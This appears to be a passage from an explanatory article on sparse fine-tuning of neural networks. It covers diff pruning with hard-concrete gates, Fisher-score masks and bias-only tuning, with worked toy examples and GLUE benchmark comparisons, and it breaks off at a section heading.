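# Sparse Fine-Tuning: Adapting a Neural Network by Changing Only a Chosen Few of Its Weights

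## What a sparse weight update is and how it is counted

Sparse fine-tuning adapts a trained neural network to a new task by changing a small share of its weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Weights are the numbers that determine what output the network computes from a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. An early method of this kind for language models dates from 2020. The idea has since spread to image models, reinforcement learning and attempts to inspect what training did to a model.

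### From a gradient step to a difference vector

Nearly all such networks learn by the same cycle, which Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, lay out in a long survey. The network computes an output for a training example. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the desired one into a single number. A backward pass through the network then yields the gradient, which has one entry per weight and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

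θ ← θ − η g

Here θ is the list of all the weights, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimizers add refinements, such as averaging over recent gradients.

Pretraining is the long first run of this cycle, on broad data such as large collections of text, and it produces the pretrained weights θ. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from θ and uses data for a particular task. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. Whatever happens in that run, subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a difference vector δ, with one entry per weight, so that

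θ′ = θ + δ

Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) call this rewriting trivial in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, but it is useful because it separates θ, which many tasks can share, from δ, which belongs to one task. After full fine-tuning, δ has one entry for every weight in the model. For GPT-3 that means another 175 billion numbers for every task, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA*. A sparse update is a δ in which most entries are exactly zero.

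### Counting the change

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones as long as θ, with a 1 wherever a weight may change and a 0 wherever it must stay fixed. Density is the share of weights that change, and update sparsity is the share that do not. If n is the number of weights and ‖δ‖₀ the number of nonzero entries in δ, then

density = ‖δ‖₀ / n  and  update sparsity = 1 − ‖δ‖₀ / n

Take a toy network whose only weights form a 3 by 3 matrix, and suppose fine-tuning changes two of them:

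```
  pretrained θ             difference δ            fine-tuned θ′

 0.8  −0.3   0.5          0     0.2   0           0.8  −0.1   0.5
 0.1   0.9  −0.7     +    0     0     0     =     0.1   0.9  −0.7
−0.4   0.2   0.6         −0.1   0     0          −0.5   0.2   0.6
```

The density is 2/9, about 22%, and the update sparsity is 7/9, about 78%. If the positions are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, the update can be stored as two pairs, (2, +0.2) and (7, −0.1), which are enough to rebuild θ′ from θ. Storing the new values instead, as (2, −0.1) and (7, −0.5), works equally well, and both conventions are in use. Among the systems *AReaL-DTE* (2026) covers for sending weights between machines, PULSE transmits new values and ROSE computes differences. The choice matters when adding two updates together, which makes sense only for differences.

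A sparse update must also store the positions of the changed weights. Hoefler and colleagues compare a bitmap, which uses one bit for every position, zero or not, with a coordinate list, which uses log₂ n bits (rounded up) for each nonzero entry among n positions. For the toy matrix, the bitmap takes nine bits and the coordinate list takes eight. In a space of 100 million weights, each coordinate takes 27 bits, so the address of a changed weight can take more room than its 16-bit value, and a coordinate list is smaller than a bitmap only below a density of about 4%. Storing the gaps between successive positions instead of full coordinates shrinks the addresses.

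Papers on sparse fine-tuning use "sparsity" for two opposite quantities, the share of weights that change and the share that don't, so their figures can't be compared without checking which one is meant. Guo and colleagues set a "target sparsity rate" of 0.5%, meaning that 0.5% of the weights change. That is a density, and the update sparsity is 99.5%. *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ansell, Ponti and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports "a sparsity of 4.3%" for updates that change 4.3% of a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses update sparsity for the unchanged share, as in the formula above.

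The figures also depend on which weights are counted and on what counts as "unchanged". A classification task usually needs a new output layer with no pretrained values. Guo's and Ansell's teams both train that layer without a sparsity restriction, so their densities describe the pretrained part of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001, and rounding in the number format can also erase a small change. Tolerance and rounding are a minor concern for enforced sparsity, which a mask or a penalty imposes during training, but a serious one for unforced sparsity, which researchers find afterwards by comparing two models whose weights were all free to change.

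### Training with a mask

Applying a mask takes one extra multiplication per step:

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Wherever the mask is 0, the gradient entry becomes 0 and the weight does not change. Ansell and colleagues implement their method this way, passing the masked gradient to the optimizer at each step.

The backward pass still computes the gradient for all the weights before the mask discards most of it. In *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) report this about their own methods, which adapt CLIP, a model that matches images to text, by changing about 0.1% of its weights at each step. The mask reduces the optimizer's memory use but not the computation in the backward pass, so a small density is a poor guide to how much compute the training took.

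Their work also shows why the density of one step can differ from the density of the finished update. One version of the method selects the weights with the largest gradients on the first batch of examples and keeps that mask throughout training. The other repeats the selection at every step. With one labelled image per class, the refreshed mask gave an average accuracy of 72.7% over eleven datasets, against 71.5% for the fixed one. The fixed mask caps the final density at 0.1%, but the refreshed mask can change different weights at different steps, so after a few hundred steps the accumulated δ could in principle cover a large part of the model.

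Setting a weight's gradient to zero does not always freeze the weight. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and this weight decay does not pass through the gradient. Its update has the form θ ← θ − η(u + λθ), where u comes from the gradients and λ sets the decay. Setting the gradient to zero removes u but leaves λθ. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, when they added Indian-language vocabulary to an existing model and meant to train only the new vocabulary rows. Over 8,000 steps the supposedly frozen rows drifted by about 4%, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with four options, ended at 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They fixed the problem by copying the frozen rows before each step, restoring them straight afterwards, and checking them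 bit for bit. That final check is better evidence that most of a model is untouched than a description of how it was trained.

### Neighbouring methods

A sparse update does not produce a sparse model. As Mukherjee and colleagues note, if θ has few zeros, then θ + δ will also have few zeros, however sparse δ is. The fine-tuned toy matrix above still has nine nonzero weights, and using it takes as much computation as before.

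Pruning is the technique most easily confused with sparse fine-tuning, since it also uses a mask of zeros and ones. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. Pruning multiplies the weights by the mask, so a 0 deletes a connection, whereas in sparse fine-tuning a 0 means that the weight keeps its pretrained value. Pruning the toy matrix with the mask from the example would set every weight except −0.3 and −0.4 to zero. The name "diff pruning" adds to the confusion, because Guo and colleagues prune the difference vector and keep all the pretrained weights.

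Adapters leave the original weights unchanged and insert small new layers between the existing ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while adding 3.6% new parameters per task. The extra layers slow the network down. Hu, Shen and colleagues measured delays of 21% to 30% on a mid-sized GPT-2 model when it handled one short input at a time. A sparse update causes no such delay because it doesn't change the network's architecture.

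LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed instead. It writes the change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices and trains only those. For a 3 by 3 matrix the thinnest version multiplies a column of three numbers by a row of three. With the column (1, 2, −1) and the row (0.1, 0.2, −0.1), the product is

```
 0.1   0.2  −0.1
 0.2   0.4  −0.2
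−0.1  −0.2   0.1
```

Six stored numbers have changed all nine weights, and every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. LoRA therefore restricts the directions in which a matrix can move, but not which entries can change. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes this as a contrast between the form of an update and its location. Once merged into the model, a LoRA update usually has a density close to 100% in the matrices it touches, so the small "trainable parameter" counts in LoRA papers are not densities.

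A later sparse fine-tuning method takes its name from an idea in pruning research, the lottery ticket hypothesis. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting values, matches the accuracy of the whole in no more training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again, usually over several rounds. On small image-recognition networks, the winning tickets were 10–20% of the original size or less. In one digit-reading network, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new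 random starting values, the subnetworks learned more slowly and were less accurate. The lottery in the name refers to this dependence on the initial random draw. In the later method, Ansell and colleagues use the same sequence of training, selecting and resetting, but they start from a pretrained model and leave the unselected weights at their pretrained values, whereas Frankle and Carbin set them to zero.

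### Why researchers wanted sparse updates

The first motive for sparse updates was to save storage. Guo and colleagues had in mind phones and similar devices, where tasks arrive one after another and a full copy of the model for each would not fit. Sparse updates now also reduce the data sent between machines. Reinforcement learning systems often train a model on one group of machines and run it on another, so they must repeatedly send the new weights from the first group to the second. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sends only the positions and values of the changed weights, and cuts the traffic by a factor of up to about 100 after compression.

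Fine-tuning on new material also tends to damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as forgetting. Leaving most weights unchanged seems likely to limit this damage, and the evidence is encouraging but indirect. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), a model learned new facts, and its score on an older question-answering test then fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and only 11% with sparse updates, for the same amount of new knowledge. That model has special memory layers built to take sparse updates, so the result does not carry over directly to masks on ordinary weights. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the method on a small language model and again found little forgetting, but the model also gained less on the new task than it did under LoRA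 or full fine-tuning, which may explain some of the protection.

Ansell and colleagues wanted updates that they could add together. They train one difference vector for a language and another for a task, then use θ + δ_language + δ_task for a combination that no training data covers. Covering four tasks in 35 languages would take 140 separate models but only 39 difference vectors. Sparsity helps because the two vectors then seldom change the same weights. If each changes a random 4.3% of the weights, they overlap on less than 0.2% of all weights.

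Researchers later hoped that sparse updates would help them understand what fine-tuning changes in a model. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) treats a small set of changed weights as the location of a new skill, and their changes as a compact description of that skill. Work on models that are sparse throughout gives this hope some support. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the parts of the network needed for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in comparable dense models. But a sparsely updated model is still dense, and each changed weight acts through millions of unchanged ones. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues start from the observation that weight differences are "not generally interpretable". Reducing the number of differences may not make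 them easier to interpret.

Two questions remain for the methods and experiments that follow. If changing half a percent of the weights achieves nearly as much as full fine-tuning, does the capacity to learn the task lie in those particular weights, or would almost any half percent have worked? And if an auditor checking a changed model for undeclared effects can list every weight that moved, how much does the list help them understand what the change does?

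## Diff pruning: learning which weights to change during training

Diff pruning selects which weights to change during training. Guo, Rush and Kim developed it in 2020 and tested it mainly on BERT-large, a text-processing network with 340 million weights, small by current standards. Earlier that year, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) had found in *How fine can fine-tuning be?* that a fine-tuned BERT stays close to its pretrained weights. This closeness alone doesn't save storage, because a small change to a weight takes as much space to store as a large one. Guo and colleagues therefore included the number of changed weights in the quantity that training minimizes.

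### Why the count gives no gradient

That quantity is the ordinary loss L plus a charge of λ for every weight that changes:

L(θ + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀

The L0 norm, ‖δ‖₀, counts the changed weights, so a weight that moves by 0.0001 adds as much as one that moves by 1. A more familiar penalty, the L1 norm, adds up the sizes of the changes. It also drives many entries to zero, but by shrinking all of them, including the ones the task needs. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) gives this as a reason to prefer the L0 norm.

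Gradient descent can't use the count directly. If an entry of δ is 0.3, a small change to it leaves the count the same, so the slope is zero. If the entry is exactly 0, any change raises the count by one, so the slope is undefined. The gradient therefore gives no information about which entries to remove. Trying every mask is also impractical, since n weights allow 2ⁿ of them. The nine-weight toy matrix has 512 masks, and for BERT-large the number of masks has about 102 million digits.

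### Gates that training can adjust

To get around this, Guo and colleagues split the difference vector into two parts:

δ = z ⊙ w

Here w holds a proposed change for every weight, and z is a mask of gates, where 0 blocks a change and 1 lets it through. Diff pruning makes each gate random and gives it a trainable number α. A higher α makes the gate more likely to be open. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the gates' probabilities of being open, and it varies smoothly with α even though the actual count does not.

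This fixes the penalty but not the loss, because a gate that is always fully open or fully shut still passes no gradient back to α. Louizos and colleagues had solved the same problem for pruning with the hard-concrete distribution, a random gate that often lands on exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also take any value in between. For each gate, the training program draws a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

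s = σ(log u − log(1 − u) + α)

s̄ = s(r − l) + l

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so s can come close to 0 but never reach it. The next line stretches this range to run from l, which is below 0, to r, which is above 1. The last line clamps values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which produces exact zeros. When a draw lands between these limits, z changes smoothly with α, so a gradient can flow. A clamped draw contributes nothing to the loss gradient for α, but over many draws the noise smooths out the sharp corners that clamping creates.

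The probability that a gate is not zero follows in a few steps. The gate is open when s̄ > 0, which means s > −l/(r − l). Undoing σ on both sides turns this into

log u − log(1 − u) > log(−l/r) − α

For a uniform u, the left-hand side exceeds any number c with probability σ(−c). The gate is therefore open with probability σ(α − log(−l/r)), and adding this up over all weights gives the expected count:

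E‖δ‖₀ = Σᵢ σ(αᵢ − log(−l/r))

Training then minimizes the average loss over random draws of u, plus λ times this sum, and adjusts w and α together by ordinary gradient steps.

### The numbers in practice

Guo and colleagues set l = −1.5 and r = 1.5. Then −l/r = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the chance of an open gate is simply σ(α). They start every α at 5, which gives a 99.3% chance, and every w at 0. Training thus begins at exactly the pretrained model, with nearly every gate open but no change yet to let through. For a gate to have only a 0.5% chance of being open, its α has to fall to about −5.3. The formulas also give the split between full and partial opening:

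| α | Gate exactly 0 | Gate between 0 and 1 | Gate exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 96.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| −5.3 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Suppose the draw is u = 0.7 and the proposed change w is 0.02. With α = 0, s is 0.7, s̄ is 0.6 and the gate is 0.6, so the weight moves by 0.012. With α = 5, the same draw gives s̄ = 1.49, which the clamp turns into 1, so the weight moves by the full 0.02. With α = −5.3, it gives s̄ = −1.47, which the clamp turns into 0, so the weight stays at its pretrained value.

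The penalty λ is only 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, but summed over 340 million gates it comes to about 42 at the start of training and about 0.2 once the expected density has dropped to 0.5%. For comparison, a two-way classifier that guesses at random has a loss of about 0.69. The penalty therefore pushes very strongly toward closing gates at first, and later becomes comparable to the loss.

### From a penalty to an exact budget

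When this round of training ends, one last draw of u fixes the gates and therefore δ. The penalty controls the density only indirectly, so the density varied by task even with the same λ. It was 0.6% on SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), 3.3% on STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), and 1.4% on average over the GLUE tasks.

One could search for the λ that gives the desired density, but each attempt requires a full training run. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a pruning experiment in which this search took seven runs to reach 50% density, while treating the density as a constraint took one. The constrained method adjusts λ during training, raising it while the network is too dense and lowering it once the network is sparser than required.

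Guo and colleagues instead sort the entries of δ by absolute value, keep the largest 0.5% (1.7 million for BERT-large) and set the rest to zero. With this mask fixed, they train the remaining entries for another three to five passes through the data. The cut itself lowered the average GLUE validation score only from 84.9 to 84.8.

The retraining mattered much more. Without it, the score fell from 84.9 to 81.4 before the cut, when the average density was still 1.4%. This is probably because the entries of w had trained with gates that kept changing at random, and the final draw fixed one combination of gates that they had not adapted to. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, still count this mismatch between training and use among the main drawbacks of hard-concrete gates, and they replace the random draw with a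 fixed function. Their other complaint, that the gates can't go above 1, matters less for diff pruning because w can grow as large as necessary, whereas Huang and colleagues freeze all the weights and train only the gates.

### Gates for whole matrices

In the basic version, every weight has a gate of its own and nothing links neighbouring weights. The structured version adds a second gate for each group of weights. A group is one weight matrix or one bias vector, which is a list of constants that a layer adds to its output, and BERT-large has 393 such groups. A weight changes only if both gates are open:

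δᵢ = zᵢ · z_group · wᵢ

The probability of a nonzero entry is the product of the two gate probabilities. If both values of α are 5, it is 98.7%. If the group's α falls to −5.3, the probability is at most 0.5% for every weight in the group. A single trainable number can therefore switch off changes to an entire matrix of perhaps a million weights. Weights in an open group still have their own gates, so it is possible for only a few of them to change. Earlier group methods used one gate for all members, so a group changed as a whole or not at all.

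### How well it worked

On the GLUE test sets, the structured version at 0.5% density had the same average score as full fine-tuning. The averages below leave out the GLUE task QNLI because its test set had changed since the earlier adapter work that Guo and colleagues used for comparison.

| Method on BERT-large | Density | GLUE test average |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.6 |
| Structured diff pruning | 0.5% | 80.6 |
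| Unstructured diff pruning | 0.5% | 79.4 |
| Magnitude pruning of an ordinary fine-tune | 0.5% | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuning one late layer | 3.8% | 68.2 |

The most informative comparison is with magnitude pruning. For that baseline, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, kept the 0.5% of weights that had moved most, and trained those further, which Ansell and colleagues later developed into a separate method. The baseline had the same density and also a second round of training, but it scored 5.1 points below structured diff pruning. It fell 7 to 10 points short of full fine-tuning on the four tasks with the smallest training sets, and less than 4 points short on the others. At least at this density, how far a weight moves in unrestricted fine-tuning is a rather poor guide to which weights can adapt the model when the rest are fixed.

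Diff pruning tied with full fine-tuning in the original tests but scored lower in later ones. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, ran the published code on BERT-large at 0.5% density and got an average of 81.5, against 82.5 for full fine-tuning. (Their averages include QNLI and combine some of the scores differently, so only the gap is comparable with the original result.) Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found a gap of about two points, 72.7 against 74.8, on RoBERTa-base, with ten runs for each of seven small tasks. But their implementation chose a new mask every 600 steps, and on the task they plotted, each new mask sent the training error back almost to its starting level. Guo and colleagues' original method prunes only once, so this result is weaker evidence against it than the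 one-point gap on BERT-large.

Diff pruning also performed well at a range of densities. On the validation sets, the structured version averaged 82.5 at 0.1% density, 84.5 at 0.25%, 84.8 at 0.5% and 85.1 at 1%, compared with 85.0 for full fine-tuning. The density required varied by task. On SST-2, changing 0.1% of the weights, or 340,000, was enough to come within a point of full fine-tuning. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the score rose from 58.0 at the lowest density to 66.3 at the highest, compared with 62.8 for full fine-tuning. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the highest sparse score was 86.6, a point below full fine-tuning.

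Guo and colleagues also tested diff pruning on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. The F1 score measures how much the words it picks out overlap with the correct answer. Full fine-tuning scored 90.8. The structured version scored 91.1 at 0.5% density and 93.2 at 1%, and the unstructured version scored 92.1 at 1%. They suggest that limiting the number of changes reduces overfitting, where the model learns quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new examples. That may well be right, though the second round of training could account for some of the gain.

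### Where the changes fell

Diff pruning chooses weights separately for each task, so its choices can roughly show which parts of the network change for that task. Guo and colleagues measured how the changed weights were distributed across layers. The distribution varied between tasks but was similar for related ones. QNLI resembled QQP (both involve questions), and STS-B resembled MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. The embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, changed very little on every task. Five runs on SST-2 gave noticeably different distributions, but the first layer changed considerably more than the others in all five.

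Guo and colleagues found further evidence that placement matters. When they allowed changes only in the fully connected layers that follow self-attention (the part of the network that moves information between words), the results were much worse. They think diff pruning needs fewer new numbers than adapters because it can change any part of the network, while adapters act only at fixed points.

These results do not show that a skill sits in the particular weights that diff pruning selects. The comparison between runs covers only layers, and two runs could each make a tenth of their changes in the first layer without changing any of the same weights. The exact cutoff also makes the selection somewhat arbitrary, because entries of nearly equal size can fall on opposite sides of it. Fu and colleagues give the example of two mask scores, 0.99 and 1, when only one weight can be kept. Raising the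 lower score by 0.01 and lowering the higher one by the same amount is enough to change which weight is kept.

Which weights change also depends on the method. With the same model, tasks and 0.5% density, the structured version left an average of 28.1% of the 393 groups unchanged, and the unstructured version only 6.3%. The difference comes from the group gates, which make it easier to leave a whole matrix unchanged. The unstructured version changed most of BERT's matrices and lost just over a point, so the 28.1% doesn't show that more than a quarter of them are useless for these tasks.

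The scores show that changing only 0.5% of BERT-large's weights can come close to full fine-tuning on these tasks. Finding out whether the chosen weights are special would require freezing them and training others, or drawing the mask at random, as later experiments did. Radiya-Dixit and Wang had already found reason to doubt that they are. They adapted BERT to tasks just by setting some of its pretrained weights to zero, and reported "surprisingly many good solutions".

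The structured version gives an auditor fewer places to look. It left 64.6% of the groups untouched on SST-2, or about 254 of the 393, but only 12.2% on STS-B. Because a bias vector and a large matrix each count as one group, these percentages give little idea of how much of the model the untouched groups make up. The auditor has no fixed set of groups to watch across tasks, either. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, also saw this as a drawback, because hardware with most of the weights built in would need the changeable ones to be the same for every task.

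### What it costs

At 0.5% density, diff pruning changes 1.7 million of BERT-large's 340 million weights. Guo and colleagues use four bytes for each value and four for its position, which makes 13.6 MB per task. They give 1,297 MB for a full copy of the model, but the two figures seem to use slightly different megabytes, since 340 million weights at four bytes each take 1,360 million bytes. In the same units, the update is a hundredth the size of the full copy, and positions take up half of it. A set of adapters with 3.6% new parameters needs no positions but still takes 49 MB.

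Diff pruning takes more time and memory than ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step took about 1.5 to 2 times as long, and the retraining adds further time. Memory use rises because every weight needs both a proposed change and a gate parameter. For BERT-large's 340 million weights, the program has to train about 680 million numbers to produce 1.7 million stored changes, and most optimizers keep running averages for every number they train. This was manageable on BERT-large because the intermediate results for each batch of examples took up most of the memory anyway, but Guo and colleagues warned that it could become a problem for larger models. With 70 billion weights, the same procedure would have to train 140 billion numbers. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) judged the sparse methods of that period, including diff pruning, unsuitable for adapting large language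 models.

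## Fisher masks and bias-only tuning: choosing the weights before training

Diff pruning has to train two numbers for every weight to produce a mask. A faster approach is to score the weights once, before fine-tuning starts, and keep the resulting mask. The FISH Mask, which Sung, Nair and Raffel published in 2021, works this way. Liao, Meng and Monz (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency*, timed both methods on MNLI, a GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 393,000 training examples. Diff pruning took 19.9 hours to produce its mask, and the FISH Mask took 1 minute 39 seconds.

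### What the Fisher score measures

A classifier gives each possible output y a probability p(y|x) for an input x. The Fisher information of a weight θᵢ is the expected squared derivative of the log-probability:

Fᵢ = E_x E_{y∼p(y|x)} [(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

The inner expectation is taken over outputs drawn from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labels. If the weights change by a small δ, the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about ½ Σᵢ Fᵢδᵢ². Changing a weight with a higher score therefore changes the outputs more. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) specifies that this comparison holds for small changes of equal size.

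The full Fisher information is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, about 10¹⁷ for BERT-large. Researchers usually keep only the diagonal, as in the sum above. The diagonal has one entry per weight, so it ignores how weights act together.

The empirical Fisher uses the true label yⱼ of each of N training examples instead of averaging over the model's own outputs:

F̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (∂ log p(yⱼ|xⱼ) / ∂θᵢ)²

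The usual classification loss is −log p(y|x), so each term is the square of one example's gradient entry. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, warned that this shortcut is much worse than the true Fisher for shaping an optimizer's steps. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed that it does not generally capture the curvature of the loss. But choosing a mask only requires ranking the weights, and Sung and colleagues found that masks from both versions averaged 82.5 on the GLUE validation sets at 0.5% density.

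### A case with three weights

The two versions can still disagree. Take a classifier with weights θ = (0, 1.1, 0) that gives label 1 the probability p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θᵢ is then (y − p)xᵢ. Three examples give these values:

| Example | Input x | True label | p | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
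| B | (2, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Average derivative | | | | 0 | −0.60 | 0.33 |
| Empirical Fisher | | | | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.17 |
| Fisher | | | | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The scores for θ₂ differ because the model is confidently wrong about C. The empirical version uses only the derivative for C's actual label, −1.8, whose square is 3.24. The Fisher averages the squares over both labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. Label 1 has a probability of 0.9 and a derivative of only 0.2, so the average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. Dividing by the three examples gives scores of 1.08 for the empirical version and 0.12 for the Fisher.

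If the mask has room for only one weight, the empirical Fisher picks θ₂, which is useful because lowering θ₂ corrects C. The Fisher picks θ₁, but training θ₁ alone can't reduce the loss, because example A pushes it up and B pushes it down equally hard. The score doesn't reflect this conflict because squaring removes the gradients' signs. θ₃ scores low in both versions, although raising it would improve both A and B. A high score shows that a weight strongly affects the outputs, but not whether changing it would help.

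### The FISH Mask

The name stands for "Fisher-Induced Sparse uncHanging". Sung and colleagues build and use the mask as follows:

1. Add the output layer that the task needs, with random starting values.
2. Take 1,024 labelled examples, run a backward pass for each, square the gradient entries and average them.
3. Set the mask to 1 for the weights with the highest averages, as many as the chosen density allows, and to 0 for all others.
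4. Fine-tune with this mask for seven passes through the data, always training the new output layer as well.

Scoring needs very little data: 32 examples were enough to reach the best validation score. It also seems to survive the random output layer, even though every gradient in step 2 passes through it. The GLUE test results for BERT-large were:

| Method | Density | Average | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
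| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 82.5 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| FISH Mask | 0.5% | 82.6 | 61.6 | 86.5 |
| Diff pruning | 0.5% | 81.5 | 61.0 | 85.6 |
| Random mask | 0.5% | 76.8 | 43.2 | 87.7 |
| FISH Mask | 0.08% | 81.3 | 56.4 | 85.7 |
| Bias terms only | 0.08% | 81.2 | 60.3 | 85.0 |

The random mask scored 5.8 points lower than the FISH Mask on average and 18 points lower on CoLA, but it had the best score of any method on STS-B. How much the selection rule matters therefore depends heavily on the task.

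The tie with full fine-tuning did not carry over to RoBERTa-large, where Liao and colleagues measured 88.0 for the FISH Mask and 87.9 for diff pruning, against 89.3 for full fine-tuning.

Even the short scoring run may be unnecessary, because many optimizers already keep a running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) ranked BERT-large's weights by that average and got almost the same results as with the Fisher. But the test was lenient, because it kept half of the fine-tuned weights and reset the rest. At 50% density, two rankings can differ a good deal without much effect.

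### Training on several machines

A fixed mask also lets several machines, or workers, train one model while exchanging little data. Each worker updates its own copy for a number of steps, and then a central server adds up the changes. With M workers and n weights, each exchange normally moves 2Mn numbers. If only k weights can change, each worker sends k numbers and receives the changes from all the others, for a total of M²k. With two workers, that is 4k numbers instead of 4n.

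Sung and colleagues tested the FISH Mask in distributed training on GLUE, with two workers and 0.5% density. With 10 steps between exchanges, it averaged 84.5, against 84.6 when every weight could change. With 100 steps, it fell to 83.5, while unrestricted training scored 85.0. A random mask dropped from 80.9 to 78.0. Each worker trained a separate half of the mask in these runs, but sharing one mask worked better.

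Training from scratch needed a higher density. Sung and colleagues trained ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Sparse updates did poorly unless five passes of ordinary training came first. After those passes, a 2% mask still fell short of standard training, but a 10% mask came close, with traffic equal to only two copies of the model.

### BitFit: letting the architecture choose

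A typical layer computes Wx + b. BitFit, from Ben-Zaken and colleagues, trains only the bias vectors b and the new output layer. It doesn't need to score the weights, and it uses the same mask for every task. The biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in BERT-base and 0.08% in BERT-large.

On BERT-large, BitFit averaged 84.2 on the GLUE validation sets, against 84.1 for full fine-tuning in the same setup. On the test sets it averaged 80.9, against 81.5. It did best where training data was scarce. On RTE, a version of the MNLI task with 2,500 examples, it scored 1.3 points higher than full fine-tuning, though its scores varied by more than that between runs. On QQP, with 364,000 examples, it scored 2.1 points lower. Ben-Zaken and colleagues confirmed the trend by training on SQuAD subsets of increasing size. BitFit was ahead on the small subsets and full fine-tuning on the large ones.

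They take their results as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining and teaches the model little that is new. The trend with data size also fits a simpler explanation, that a few hundred thousand biases can't absorb everything in a large dataset. Results on harder tasks fit this explanation too. In English–Romanian translation, Liao and colleagues report a BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) of 26.4 for BitFit and 37.3 for full fine-tuning, and BitFit also did poorly in cross-lingual transfer. The architecture fixes the number of biases, so BitFit can't be given more capacity, and T5, a widely used language model, has no biases to tune.

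To test whether biases are special, Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly chosen weights in BERT-base. The average score was 82.4 with biases, 78.5 with random weights, and 79.5 with randomly chosen whole rows and columns. So the choice of weights matters at this density. But choosing them by a score computed from task data did no better than simply choosing the biases. The FISH Mask and BitFit were 0.1 points apart in Sung and colleagues' tests at 0.08% density.

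Some biases have no effect on the model's output. Self-attention compares a "query" from one word with a "key" from every word, then turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1. A bias on the keys shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which leaves the shares unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero, and Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that it never changed during training. Training only the query biases and those of one feed-forward layer, 0.04% of the model, still gave an average score of 81.1.

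An auditor knows before training which weights BitFit can change, about 270,000 biases in BERT-large for any task. Those biases are spread over every layer, however, so the list does little to narrow down which part of the computation has changed.

### Child-Tuning and PaFi

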